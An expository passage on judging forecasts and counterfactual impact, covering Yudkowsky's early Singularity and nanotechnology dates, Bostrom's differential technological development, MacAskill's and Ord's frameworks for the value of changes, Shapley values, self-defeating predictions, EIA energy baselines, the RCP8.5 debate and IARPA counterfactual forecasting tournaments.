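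In reply, a commenter quoted a later dialogue in which Yudkowsky makes fun of his younger self, a "teenaged futurist" who had expected nanowar before 2015 and seed AI in 2020, and admits that he was simply wrong. Yudkowsky excuses him for not giving a probability distribution, because almost nobody did so in 1999. But *The Plan to Singularity* gave 65% and 95% ranges for nanotechnology, which were too narrow and centered on the wrong dates, and in October 2001 Yudkowsky told the list, "I'm quantitative and probabilistic."

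Others thought Garfinkel was asking the wrong question. One researcher argued that pioneers will always have mixed records, and that what matters is which ideas they get others to take seriously. Whether Yudkowsky should be 90% confident or only 45% would rarely change a grant decision.

Another commenter disagreed, giving an example that also shows a limit to Yudkowsky's rule that only shifts in probability matter. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, then preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone helps in only one world out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 50%, it helps in half of them. The likelihood of one catastrophe therefore affects how much work on all the others can achieve. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, mostly because of a technology that never arrived. Anyone who believed him would have discounted work on later dangers by at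 least 70%.

Garfinkel narrowed his claim later in the discussion. He didn't dispute that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but said this was a separate question from whether Yudkowsky's probabilities deserved extra weight. People who took AI risk seriously still needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%. He also recommended AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's list of agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky, calling it more useful overall than his own post.

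### The world without the Institute

Garfinkel scored Yudkowsky's dates as ordinary predictions, but the CRNS dates were conditional. Yudkowsky could miss one because his estimate was bad, because the pace of progress changed or because somebody intervened.

This hardly helps Yudkowsky on nanotechnology. The Institute did nothing that could have held assemblers back by 16 years. He also couldn't easily blame a slowdown in research, at least at first, because in 2001 he reported that nanotechnology was moving faster than he had expected. The estimate was bad, but the rest of the projection, in which assemblers lead to an arms race and then to extinction, has never been tested. Drexler and Gubrud could still be right about what would happen if somebody built an assembler.

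AI is different because the Institute spent two decades trying to affect it. Suppose a self-improving AI arrives in 2028. Without the Institute, it might have arrived in 2020, in which case the Institute delayed it by eight years, or in 2035, in which case the Institute brought it forward by seven. Everything observed so far fits both possibilities equally well, so the CRNS date of 2020 could be badly wrong even if it looks nearly right.

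Even the direction of the Singularity Institute's effect is unclear from its activities. By the time of its *Strategic Plan* (2011), its mission was to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and it described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The plan mentioned nanotechnology only as a field whose funders might also give the Institute a grant. The Institute's warnings may have made some people more cautious, but it also ran an annual conference for about 1,000 people and called itself a "networking center for scientists, entrepreneurs, and investors". Such meetings can speed up a technology's development.

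The October 2001 forecast is much easier to score because the conditions it assumed, a Singularity Institute and no nuclear war, both held. Yudkowsky gave only a small chance that the Singularity would come after 2020, but it had not happened by 2026.

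## Order of arrival and the share due to one actor, 2002 to 2025

Yudkowsky's plan needed AI to arrive before nanotechnology and his own group to be the reason it did. Later writers studied these two requirements separately. Nick Bostrom worked on the order in which dangerous technologies should arrive. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, among others, worked on how much of a lasting change one actor can claim credit for.

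### Steering technology instead of stopping it

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, doubted that anyone could stop a technology with large commercial potential. The world has many independent powers, and some would evade any ban on a technology that needs no rare materials or large factories. A few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals do little harm, but a single release of destructive replicators could kill everyone. He thought people had more control over how fast each technology develops, and so perhaps over which comes first. He used the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For nanotechnology, that meant deploying defences before many countries could build weapons.

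Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, as Yudkowsky had in *Creating Friendly AI* and for the same reason. The main exception he allowed was if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading people, as den Otter had wanted, because nanotechnology would help a great deal with uploading.

Twelve years later, *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) answered the objection that steering technology is futile because somebody will build any feasible technology anyway. Bostrom noted that scientists raise this objection when a government proposes to cut their funding but almost never when it proposes an increase, although the extra money would also be wasted if others would do the work anyway. He granted much of the premise. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important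 basic capability that some possible technology could provide. But research might stop, for instance because humanity goes extinct, and even if it continues, a technology's effects depend on when it arrives, who has it and what else exists by then.

A technology that will eventually be built can still take a long time to arrive. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, asked members for inventions that people could have made profitably much earlier. The group's page, *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, lists wheeled luggage, which dates from the 1970s, and the manned balloon of 1783, which used the same principle as the paper lanterns people were flying before the year 200. Grace hadn't checked these examples, and a manned balloon needs far more cloth and heat than a lantern. But if even a few of them are valid, a feasible technology can go unbuilt for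 generations, and a delay could last long enough to be useful.

### Twenty per cent or twenty-eight

Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of extinction and superintelligence carries 20%, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%.

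Bostrom therefore reaches the surprising conclusion that the more dangerous technology should come first. This holds however large the risk from superintelligence is, as long as the risk is the same whether superintelligence arrives early or late. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Superintelligence first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20% | 28% |
| Superintelligence carries a 60% risk | 60% | 64% |
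| Safe superintelligence removes only half the danger from nanotechnology | 24% | 28% |
| Waiting halves the risk from superintelligence | 20% | 19% |

The last row reverses the answer. In this example, nanotechnology should come first if waiting would cut the risk from superintelligence to below about 11%. By 2014, Bostrom thought there were quite strong reasons to expect that risk to fall over several decades. Researchers had only recently begun to study how to control a superintelligence, and most of the best ideas dated from roughly the past ten years. More time might also bring better international cooperation.

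The eight-point advantage in the first row also assumes that nanotechnology would arrive first without the intervention. In the illustrative race with nanotechnology's median date at 2060 and the wider spread, the chance of that was about 3%. Guaranteeing the right order would then lower total risk by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, and even slightly careless haste would cancel that reduction.

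Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks to decide when to hurry. A state risk builds up as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, as the risk of nuclear war does while rival countries have the weapons. A step risk comes from a single transition. It depends mainly on how well people have prepared, and going through the transition twice as fast doesn't halve it.

Suppose superintelligence would carry a 20% step risk today, and the world faces a 0.1% state risk each year until it exists. Waiting 20 years reduces the chance of survival by about 2%, so waiting is worthwhile if the extra preparation brings the step risk below about 18.4%. If the state risk is 1% a year, the step risk would have to fall to about 2%. Somebody who expects a nanotechnological war within 15 years faces a state risk much higher than 1% a year, which is why hurrying looked obviously right in 1999.

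Acceleration matters only if it speeds up some things more than others. As Bostrom also pointed out, speeding up everything by the same factor would change nothing, because the same events would follow in the same order.

### Technologies that arrive together

It can be hard to change when one technology arrives without changing when another does. Bostrom used the term "technology coupling" for cases where developing one technology tends to lead to a second, because the second either depends on the first or is the obvious next step. His main example was brain emulation, or uploading. Researchers trying to copy a brain will learn a lot about how brains work, and others could use that knowledge to build a brain-like AI before anyone finishes an emulation.

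Suppose separate forecasts put emulation in 2050 and brain-like AI in 2060, an apparent lead of ten years for a funder who wants emulation first. If AI designers need only what emulation research will have discovered by 2045, the AI will arrive five years before the emulation. Funding to speed up the research by ten years would make both arrive earlier, in the same order.

Even the earliest of Yudkowsky's CRNS dates, which seemed to need no correction, may depend on the later ones, because unfinished work on one technology can speed up another. AI programs, for example, help design proteins today, long before anybody has built a superintelligence.

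It is also hard to decide which technologies are protective. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) found that well-informed people disagreed about many of them, and that each side thought its answer was obvious. A missile shield protects the country that owns it, but also makes a first strike by that country less risky. A brain-computer interface might help people keep up with AI, or help governments control them. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing vigorously, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Nielsen also suspects that Bostrom counted superintelligence as protective partly because many people then worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI.

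Mature technologies such as flame-retardant building materials are easy to classify. Classifying new ones requires projecting who will use them and how, so differential development can't replace forecasting. Nielsen also thought Bostrom had dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Even someone who knows which change to aim for has to ask whether it would have happened anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of an event into three factors. They consider some feature of the world that the event brings about or prolongs, such as a law or a cure:

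ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency = (ΔV / ΔT) × T × (ΔT / T)

Here T is how long the feature lasts if the event happens, ΔT is how much of that time is due to the event, and ΔV is the value the event adds. Significance is the average value of each extra year, persistence is T, and contingency is the share of T that is due to the event. Contingency equals 1 if the feature would never have existed without the event, and 0 if it would have lasted just as long anyway.

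For example, the foundation's grant for the second disease brings the cure forward from 2050 to 2045. If doctors use the cure until 2145, the significance is 4,000 cases a year and the persistence is 100 years. The contingency is 5%, because only five of those 100 years are due to the grant. The product is 20,000 cases, the same as before. If another donor would have paid for the cure by 2045, the contingency and the product are both zero.

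If doctors use the cure for 1,000 years instead, the persistence is ten times as large, but the contingency falls to 0.5% and the total is still 20,000 cases. Persistence multiplied by contingency always equals the extra duration. Therefore, if somebody else would soon have made a long-lasting change, it is no more valuable than a brief one.

The formula is true by definition, so using it doesn't correct a bad guess about what would have happened otherwise. Estimating each factor separately and multiplying the averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a new custom has a 50% chance of lasting 10 years, all due to its founder, and a 50% chance of lasting 1,000 years, none due to its founder. Multiplying the average persistence of 505 years by the average contingency of 50% gives about 250 extra years, but the true expected figure is 5. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining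 contingency under uncertainty as the expected extra duration divided by the expected total, which here is about 1%. The mistake is probably common, because customs that suit a society well tend to last and also tend to arise without any particular founder.

They also connect the framework to leverage, meaning value added per unit of effort. If progress on a problem grows with the logarithm of *W*, the amount of work people are already doing on it, the next unit of work adds progress in proportion to 1/*W*. One more researcher then adds 100 times as much to a field of ten people as to a field of 1,000. This is the usual argument for neglected problems, and Yudkowsky relied on it when he said that almost nobody was trying to build a whole mind. If progress instead grows in proportion to the work, the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first, and neglect is no reason to choose a problem.

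Most social changes fade or would have happened anyway, so high persistence and high contingency rarely go together. MacAskill expects this to change. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he describes how a government could give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, hide copies of the AI in several places and use the original to check its successors for drift in their aims. Rulers who never aged could hold on to power indefinitely, and people might learn to lock in their children's values or their own. He thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI's intelligence will begin to grow explosively within ten years. One reader replied that several such institutions with conflicting values might fight, which would keep the future evolving. The mechanisms MacAskill describes mainly increase persistence. How contingent the outcome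 is depends on whether the people who would otherwise have taken power would have locked in much the same thing.

### Four ways to change a trajectory

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height *v*(*t*) is how much value humanity produces per year at time *t*, and it ends at time τ, when humanity does. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

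V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to τ

An action's value is the area under the new curve minus the area under the old one. Calculating this usually requires knowing the shape of the whole future, but Ord found four simple changes for which a few numbers are enough. In the table, v̄ is the average height of the curve, and the end date stays fixed.

| Change | Effect on the curve | Value added |
|---|---|---|
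| Advancement | Everything happens δt years earlier | about (v(τ) − v(0)) × δt |
| Speed-up | Events unfold faster by a factor γ | about (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ |
| Gain | Every year improves by the same amount δv | δv × τ |
| Enhancement | Every year improves by the same factor γ | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ |

An advancement of one year moves the curve one year to the left, which cuts off its first year, worth about *v*(0). If the end date is fixed, say because the Sun burns out, humanity also gets one more year at the end, worth about *v*(τ). The years in between are worth the same but come earlier, so the net gain is about *v*(τ) − *v*(0). If a year is worth 1 unit now and 5 units at the end, advancing all progress by one year adds 4 units.

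But if humanity ends because it invents something lethal, a general advance in progress brings that invention forward too, so there is no extra year at the end and the advancement loses 1 unit. Ord notes that an advancement could still be worthwhile if it skips some of the danger in the year it removes, which is Bostrom's state risk in another form. An actor who wants to speed everything up therefore has to show that most of the danger comes from waiting.

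An advancement is worth the same whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a billion, provided the final height of the curve is the same. The value of reducing extinction risk does depend on how long humanity would last, because survival preserves the whole area under the curve. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, mostly at a level far above today's, Ord estimates that a one-year advancement is worth about as much as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks raising the chance of survival by that amount is much easier.

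Ord applies the contingency test to each type of change. A speed-up that was bound to happen eventually is only an advancement. Farming is probably one, since people invented it independently in at least five places. A scientific discovery is rarely a permanent gain, because somebody else would usually have made it later. Ord thinks preventing extinction passes the test more easily, because nobody can undo extinction. But somebody else might have prevented it, so people who work on preventing extinction also have to ask what would have happened without them.

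### Credit for a joint result

Replaceability is the extent to which somebody else would do the same thing if the actor did not. If an engineer does work worth 10 in a job where the runner-up would have done work worth 8, the engineer's counterfactual impact in that job is 2. The full figure adds the value of what the runner-up does instead and subtracts the value of what the engineer would have done elsewhere.

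When several people contribute to one result, their counterfactual impacts may not add up to its value. Suppose two donors fund a project worth 10. If the project needs both, removing either donor loses the full 10, so each has an impact of 10 and their impacts total 20. If either donor would have been enough, removing one loses nothing, so each has an impact of zero even though the project is still worth 10.

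In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) recommended a different measure, which comes from game theory. An actor's Shapley value is the average value it adds on joining the project, taken over every order in which the actors could join. If the project needs both donors, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10. If either is enough, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0. Each donor comes first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5 in both cases.

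| | Project needs both donors | Either donor is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact of each | 10 | 0 |
| Total of counterfactual impacts | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 5 | 5 |
| Total of Shapley values | 10 | 10 |

Shapley values always add up to the value of the whole project. Actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and anyone who contributes nothing gets nothing. Sempere argued that using Shapley values avoids double-counting. Suppose the project is worth 10 and needs both donors to pay 6 each. If each expects the other to pay, each counts the full 10 as their own impact, and together they spend 12 to get 10. With Shapley values, each counts only 5 in return for paying 6, so both rightly refuse.

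Now suppose the other donor has already paid and can't get the money back. The second donor's counterfactual impact is 10 and the price is 6, so the second donor should pay. The Shapley value is still 5, so a donor who relied on it would refuse and forgo a net gain of 4.

If either donor could fund the project alone at a cost of 4, neither measure reliably leads to the best outcome. Donors who consider their counterfactual impact may each leave the project to the other, and then nobody funds it. If they follow Shapley values instead, both pay, which is better than nobody paying but wastes 4. They would do best to agree that only one of them will pay.

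The Shapley value also depends on who counts as an actor. If a third party that the project needs is counted, such as the bank that transfers the money, each donor's share falls from 5 to 3.3, though neither donor's choice has changed. The number of groups to consider doubles with each added actor and passes a million at 20, so people usually have to approximate the value. Sempere admitted that their enthusiasm for the measure was "on the verge of partisanship". The Shapley value is a good way to divide credit or costs among people who are planning together, but a single actor who knows what the others will do should use counterfactual impact.

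The same arithmetic applies to harm. If either of two laboratories would build a dangerous device, each can truthfully claim that its own work makes no difference, an argument that AI companies now use about themselves. Bostrom imagined a scientist announcing that a device would soon destroy the world but that, fortunately, "we got the grant to build it". The argument is weaker than it sounds because a replacement seldom does exactly the same thing. If the rival laboratory would take a year longer, withdrawing delays the device by a year, which could be valuable if people use the time to prepare. The rival might also be more or less careful. If both laboratories use the argument, each treats the other's decision as fixed, although a joint agreement could change both decisions.

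### When nobody knows the sign

An actor can get the order of arrival and the share of credit right and still make things worse, as Yudkowsky nearly did before he reversed his view of AI. In a 2014 talk, Bostrom used the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or argument that, if taken into account, would call for a major change of direction rather than a small adjustment. There may be several such considerations, each reversing the last.

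*Superintelligence* gives the example of making people cleverer, which seems to reduce the risk from AI because cleverer researchers are more likely to work out how to control it. But they would probably also build it sooner, leaving less time for that work. Building it sooner would also shorten the period in which something else could kill everyone. Whether making people cleverer is good or bad overall depends on the sizes of these effects, which nobody has measured.

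Economic growth raises the same problem. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that growth makes AI more dangerous. He thought that making AI safe takes insights that have to come one after another, while the work of making it powerful is easier to divide among many people, so growth speeds up that work more. Grace replied that he had the sign wrong. Others thought that different factors probably mattered more. If someone is 55% confident that faster growth lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and otherwise expects it to raise the risk by one point, the expected benefit is a tenth of a point. A single good argument that lowers their confidence to 45% turns this into an equal expected harm. By Yudkowsky's own rule for navigation, the method can't settle this choice.

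The philosopher Hilary Greaves stated the problem more precisely in a 2016 paper on "cluelessness". Helping someone across a road slightly changes the timing of other people's days, and so which children they conceive. One of those children might become a tyrant, but not helping could just as easily have the same result. Since we have no reason to think either outcome more likely, the two possibilities cancel out. Greaves called this simple cluelessness and thought it harmless.

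Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Giving out mosquito nets saves lives now, but it also affects population size, economic growth and politics for generations. There are serious arguments that some of these effects are good and others bad, and the arguments don't cancel out because they are different on each side. A careful person may have a range of reasonable probabilities, and giving out nets may look better than the alternative at one end of that range and worse at the other.

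One reply is that people should use their best single estimate anyway, because even a shaky estimate gives an answer, and refusing to decide is also a decision with unknown effects. But another equally sensible estimate might give the opposite answer, and nothing in the evidence favours the first.

Others prefer to give less weight to long chains of reasoning. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, has argued against acting on detailed abstract arguments about the far future. Nielsen was also tempted to respond only to problems that are imminent or that people have very good models of. This caution is a sensible protection against mistakes in clever arguments, but it doesn't remove cluelessness, because an action chosen for its immediate benefits still has long-term effects. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill still argue for giving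 priority to the far future, and they think the case holds under many different moral views and decision rules.

A third reply is to look for actions that help on nearly every view. In 2002 Bostrom suggested peace, international cooperation and cheap programmes such as mapping the asteroids that pass near Earth. Even these aren't perfectly safe, since a good map would also help anyone who learned to steer an asteroid towards the planet, but the argument that mapping does more harm than good depends on many more unlikely steps than the argument that it helps. No such imbalance is obvious for AI, which makes Bostrom's advice to do more research first strongly appealing, but state risks keep building up while the research goes on.

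## Predictions that provoke a response, 2016 to 2026

An actor who leaves only itself out of a projection must still predict what everyone else will do, and others may be reacting to the same projection. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that people who predict disasters tend to underestimate that reaction. His examples of this sleepwalk bias include Karl Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts that resources would run out, and the millennium bug.

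Schubert saw two main causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and forecasters do not keep forecasts and warnings separate. He allowed that some might do this because a flat prediction of disaster frightens more people than a warning that begins "if nobody acts", since everyone knows that somebody will act.

He didn't claim that people always act. After readers objected, he added five conditions that make a failure more likely:

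- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- People can't easily see it, or can't tell whether it will happen, as with the 2008 financial crisis.
- People can see it, but voters care more about immediate concerns, as with climate change.
- Conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation, as in 1914.
- The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

Schubert guessed that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. If so, they sometimes expect too much of people, but more often too little. Yudkowsky's 1999 projection isn't a clear case of the bias, even though it gave treaties and shields no effect, because the nanotechnological war he feared would have met at least two of the conditions. It would have pitted rival states against each other and unfolded within days.

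Readers objected by citing disasters that people had failed to prevent. In 1914 diplomats had more than a month to settle the crisis. Hitler's generals didn't stop him from invading the Soviet Union while Germany was still fighting Britain. The crew of the *Titanic* had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats. Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases. His claim was about predictions, so a counterexample must involve people who wrongly expected others to act. The 2008 crisis comes closest. According to one reader, traders took reckless risks because they believed the monetary authorities had solved the problem of recessions.

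Another reader made the more serious objection that testing for the bias would take a representative sample of predictions and warnings, while Schubert had a handful of famous ones. Some famous averted disasters may never have been real dangers, and others passed for reasons other than people's response to the warnings. One commenter quoted the cartoonist Scott Adams, who counted nuclear war among the slow-moving disasters that humanity had seen coming and avoided. Somebody replied that the Soviet Union had peacefully fallen apart, to everyone's surprise, which is different from people foreseeing a disaster and preventing it.

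### The millennium bug and the ozone layer

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Schubert counted the problem as a catastrophe that might have happened if people had not acted. The quiet New Year is equally consistent with that account and with there having been little to avert.

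The best evidence comes from comparing countries. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, and they too had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. The comparison is imperfect, because countries that started late often relied less on computers and ran software that American suppliers had already corrected. It is therefore better evidence about the last part of the spending than about the whole effort. Some of the faults that were missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

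The evidence about the ozone layer is much better. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans, release ozone-destroying chlorine high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without those limits in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009). In their simulation, CFC production grew by 3% a year, and about two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

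The chemistry in that simulation is well established, and scientists had found the hole over Antarctica by the mid-1980s. The economics is much less certain. The simulation has CFC production growing 3% a year from 1987 to 2065, a tenfold increase, so people keep buying more CFCs every year even as the sunlight becomes dangerous. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the Protocol. The Protocol's own effect is the difference from a world where governments acted separately or later, which is smaller than the difference from a simulation where nobody ever responds, though probably still very large.

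Researchers can model the atmosphere without modelling people, so they can answer half of the ozone question well. Nobody has a comparable model of how thousands of companies' software would have failed, or how quickly their programmers would have patched it on 2 January.

Neither case is typical of the dangers that Schubert's conditions describe. The millennium bug had a fixed date and a known repair, and a company that repaired its own systems got most of the benefit. Protecting the ozone layer did involve a free-rider problem, but only a few companies made CFCs, and they could develop substitutes.

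### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton described the underlying problem eighty years before Schubert. *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) points out that a public prediction becomes part of the situation it describes. Like Schubert, Merton used Marx as his example. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and the masses would grow poorer, but his prediction helped to spread organised labour, which slowed the process. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes the opposite effect, in which a false rumour that a bank is insolvent makes its customers withdraw their money until it becomes insolvent.

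The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a published prediction can be correct even if the people it describes read it and react to it. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of an event, and the announcement affects the true probability. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true probability can't be lower, and if the forecaster announces 100%, it can't be higher. If the true probability changes without jumps as the announcement changes, at least one announcement must match the true probability that results from it. A forecaster who knows how the outcome depends on the announcement can find that number and publish it.

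A commenter on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* made the same point against the essay's claim that such predictions are paradoxical, but gave two exceptions. A forecaster may have no correct answer available if they have to name a single winner without giving probabilities, or if the subject of the forecast is determined to prove it wrong, like a friend who hears your guess at their half-marathon time and deliberately runs a different one.

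For example, suppose a disaster has a 60% probability if nobody announces any risk, and every two percentage points of announced risk make people careful enough to lower the real risk by one point. If the announced probability is *a*, the true probability is 0.6 − *a*/2.

| Announced chance | True chance after people respond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% |
| 100% | 10% |

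The only self-consistent forecast is 40%, the solution of *a* = 0.6 − *a*/2. The 60% figure is a sound projection for a world without any response, but if a forecaster publishes it as a forecast, the true chance falls to 30%, half of what was published. If a second forecaster corrects the number to 30%, people relax and the chance rises to 45%. Further corrections give 37.5% and about 41%, and they converge on 40%.

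They settle only because people respond fairly mildly. If the true chance were 0.6 − 1.5*a*, the self-consistent forecast would be 24%, but anyone who started at 30% and kept correcting would get 15%, then 37.5%, then about 4%. The swings grow, as they did for the bicycle shop owner who ordered more than the whole shortfall. A correct public forecast still exists, but forecasters won't find it by repeated correction.

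The table also shows why an honest forecaster might be tempted to exaggerate. Announcing certain disaster cuts the real risk to 10%, far below the 40% that the accurate forecast achieves. But if people lose trust and stop listening after one such announcement, the risk from each of the next two dangers of the same kind is the full 60%. The average over all three is then 43%, slightly worse than if the forecaster had published 40% each time.

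The 20-point gap between 60% and 40% is the effect of everybody's response, so an actor who claims all of it will greatly overstate its own leverage. Suppose one foundation supplies a fifth of the response. Without it, the true chance would be 0.6 − 0.4*a*, and the self-consistent forecast would be 42.9%. The foundation has therefore lowered the risk by 2.9 points, a seventh of the gap. This is less than its proportional share of 4 points, because if it stopped work, the forecast would get worse and everyone else would do more. A single forecaster can claim the whole gap only if nobody else would have noticed the danger and raised the alarm.

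### How energy baselines have scored

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, has published long-range projections for decades and checks them against what happened. Its main projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws and regulations stay unchanged and that laws with an end date expire on schedule. The scores below come from *Comparison of AEO Reference case projections with realized outcomes, 1994-2021*, a table in EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022). The electricity rows start with the 2007 edition and the others with the 1994 edition. If the projections were unbiased, about half would be too high.

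| Quantity | Projections that were too high | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from coal | 97.8% | 48.8% |
| Energy used per dollar of GDP | 96.2% | 11.7% |
| Total energy consumption | 81.3% | 9.2% |
| Carbon dioxide from energy | 79.8% | 14.6% |
| Electricity from nuclear power | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| Electricity from the sun | 19.9% | 46.2% |
| Electricity from wind | 16.2% | 29.4% |
| Electricity from natural gas | 8.1% | 19.8% |

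The projections mostly erred in the direction sleepwalk bias would suggest, with more energy use, more coal and less wind than the country got. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) attributes part of this to the unchanged-law assumption. New laws have generally reduced the energy the economy uses per dollar of output. Congress also kept extending the tax credits for wind and solar power, though the reference case assumed each time that they would expire.

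Much of the error in EIA's projections had causes other than people responding to a danger. Drillers learned to extract gas from shale far more cheaply than the model assumed, and cheap gas displaced coal in power stations. In some years gas production exceeded even the case EIA designed to show abundant supply. The 2008 crisis and the pandemic also cut demand. Coal therefore fell below the projections partly because of environmental rules and partly because of better drilling, and the scores can't separate the two. Rerunning the old models with the laws Congress later passed would help separate them, since any remaining error would have other causes. The thousands of errors are also not independent, because each year's edition covers many of the same future years as the one before it, so one surprise like shale gas makes a whole series of projections wrong.

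A baseline with a known bias can still mislead people who are estimating their own influence. A group that campaigned for wind power in 2007, and later measured its success against that year's reference case, would have credited itself with the effects of cheaper turbines and of tax credits that Congress regularly renewed.

EIA still assumes in its baseline that current laws will not change. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) concedes that some readers may find this unsatisfying, because policy rarely stays the same for long, but says that the baseline, like the Congressional Budget Office's, is a benchmark and not a prediction. The Department of Energy, EIA's parent department, ignored this distinction. Its *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook* said the new edition reflected "the disastrous path for American energy production under the Biden administration", treating the baseline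 as an evaluation of the laws it held constant. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) renamed the reference case the "Counterfactual Baseline".

The baseline's tendency to project too much fossil fuel use may not last. The 2026 baseline includes limits on greenhouse gases from power stations and vehicles. EIA also ran separate cases without those limits, but took no view on how likely a repeal was. If the government repeals them, the baseline's fossil fuel projections could turn out too low.

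### Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual"

Climate researchers argued for longer about a similar confusion. RCP8.5 is one of four scenarios that modellers prepared for the IPCC's fifth assessment, and it is named for the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre of the Earth's surface that it reaches by 2100. It assumes a large population, slow technical progress and heavy use of coal. The IPCC placed it at the top of the range of baselines without further climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual", which presented an extreme projection as a forecast.

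In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the practice of presenting RCP8.5 as "business as usual". They noted that the scenario assumes coal use will grow about fivefold by 2100 and leads to nearly 5°C of warming by then, whereas policies already in place were projected to lead to about 3°C. They wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 as an unlikely worst case.

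Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended the scenario the same year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of it, closer than to any of the other three scenarios, and argued that it was still the best guide to the middle of the century. But the four scenarios differ little in their first fifteen years, so a close match over that period is almost no evidence about coal use in 2090, just as World3's fit to decades of growth was little evidence about the collapse it projected.

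Other defences of RCP8.5 are better. An extreme scenario makes the effects of warming easier to distinguish from natural variation, and thawing permafrost might add greenhouse gases that no emissions scenario includes. These are good reasons to run RCP8.5 through a climate model, but they don't mean the world is on that course.

In 2026, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published the scenario set for the next round of climate modelling. They dropped emissions that high as no longer plausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, the growth of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. Some of these changes were responses to climate warnings and others might have happened anyway, though even cheap solar panels owe something to subsidies. Crediting climate policy with the whole difference between 5°C and 3°C would overstate its effect, because it would include preventing a coal boom that was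 probably never going to happen.

### Rerunning history in simulated worlds

An ordinary forecast can eventually be checked against what happens, but a projection of what would have happened otherwise usually can't, because history runs only once. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to test such projections. Its announcement, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, said that little research had measured the accuracy of counterfactual forecasts, although organisations base most of their lessons from past failures on them. According to IARPA, hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations, which the organisers could run again with one action changed. Barbara Mellers told Luckbox in *The Superforecasters* that one of the competing teams belonged to her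 and Philip Tetlock, psychologists whose volunteers had won an earlier IARPA tournament on real events.

*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes an IARPA-funded competition of this kind. Each participant trained for one hour on one of five simulations, such as the board game Stratego, and for three hours on a method of reasoning. Teams of three then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three altered histories. Members first studied what had really happened in the game, listed the causes of the outcome and made a forecast. They then discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

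Widmer and colleagues tested ten ways of combining the members' answers. Averaging in each person's first forecast along with the final one worked best, lowering the error score by 0.0066 compared with a plain average. Giving more weight to members who had been accurate about the real outcomes worsened the score by 0.0019. Skill at predicting what does happen may not carry over to predicting what would have happened, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence. They also only compare the methods with one another, so they don't show how good the forecasts were.

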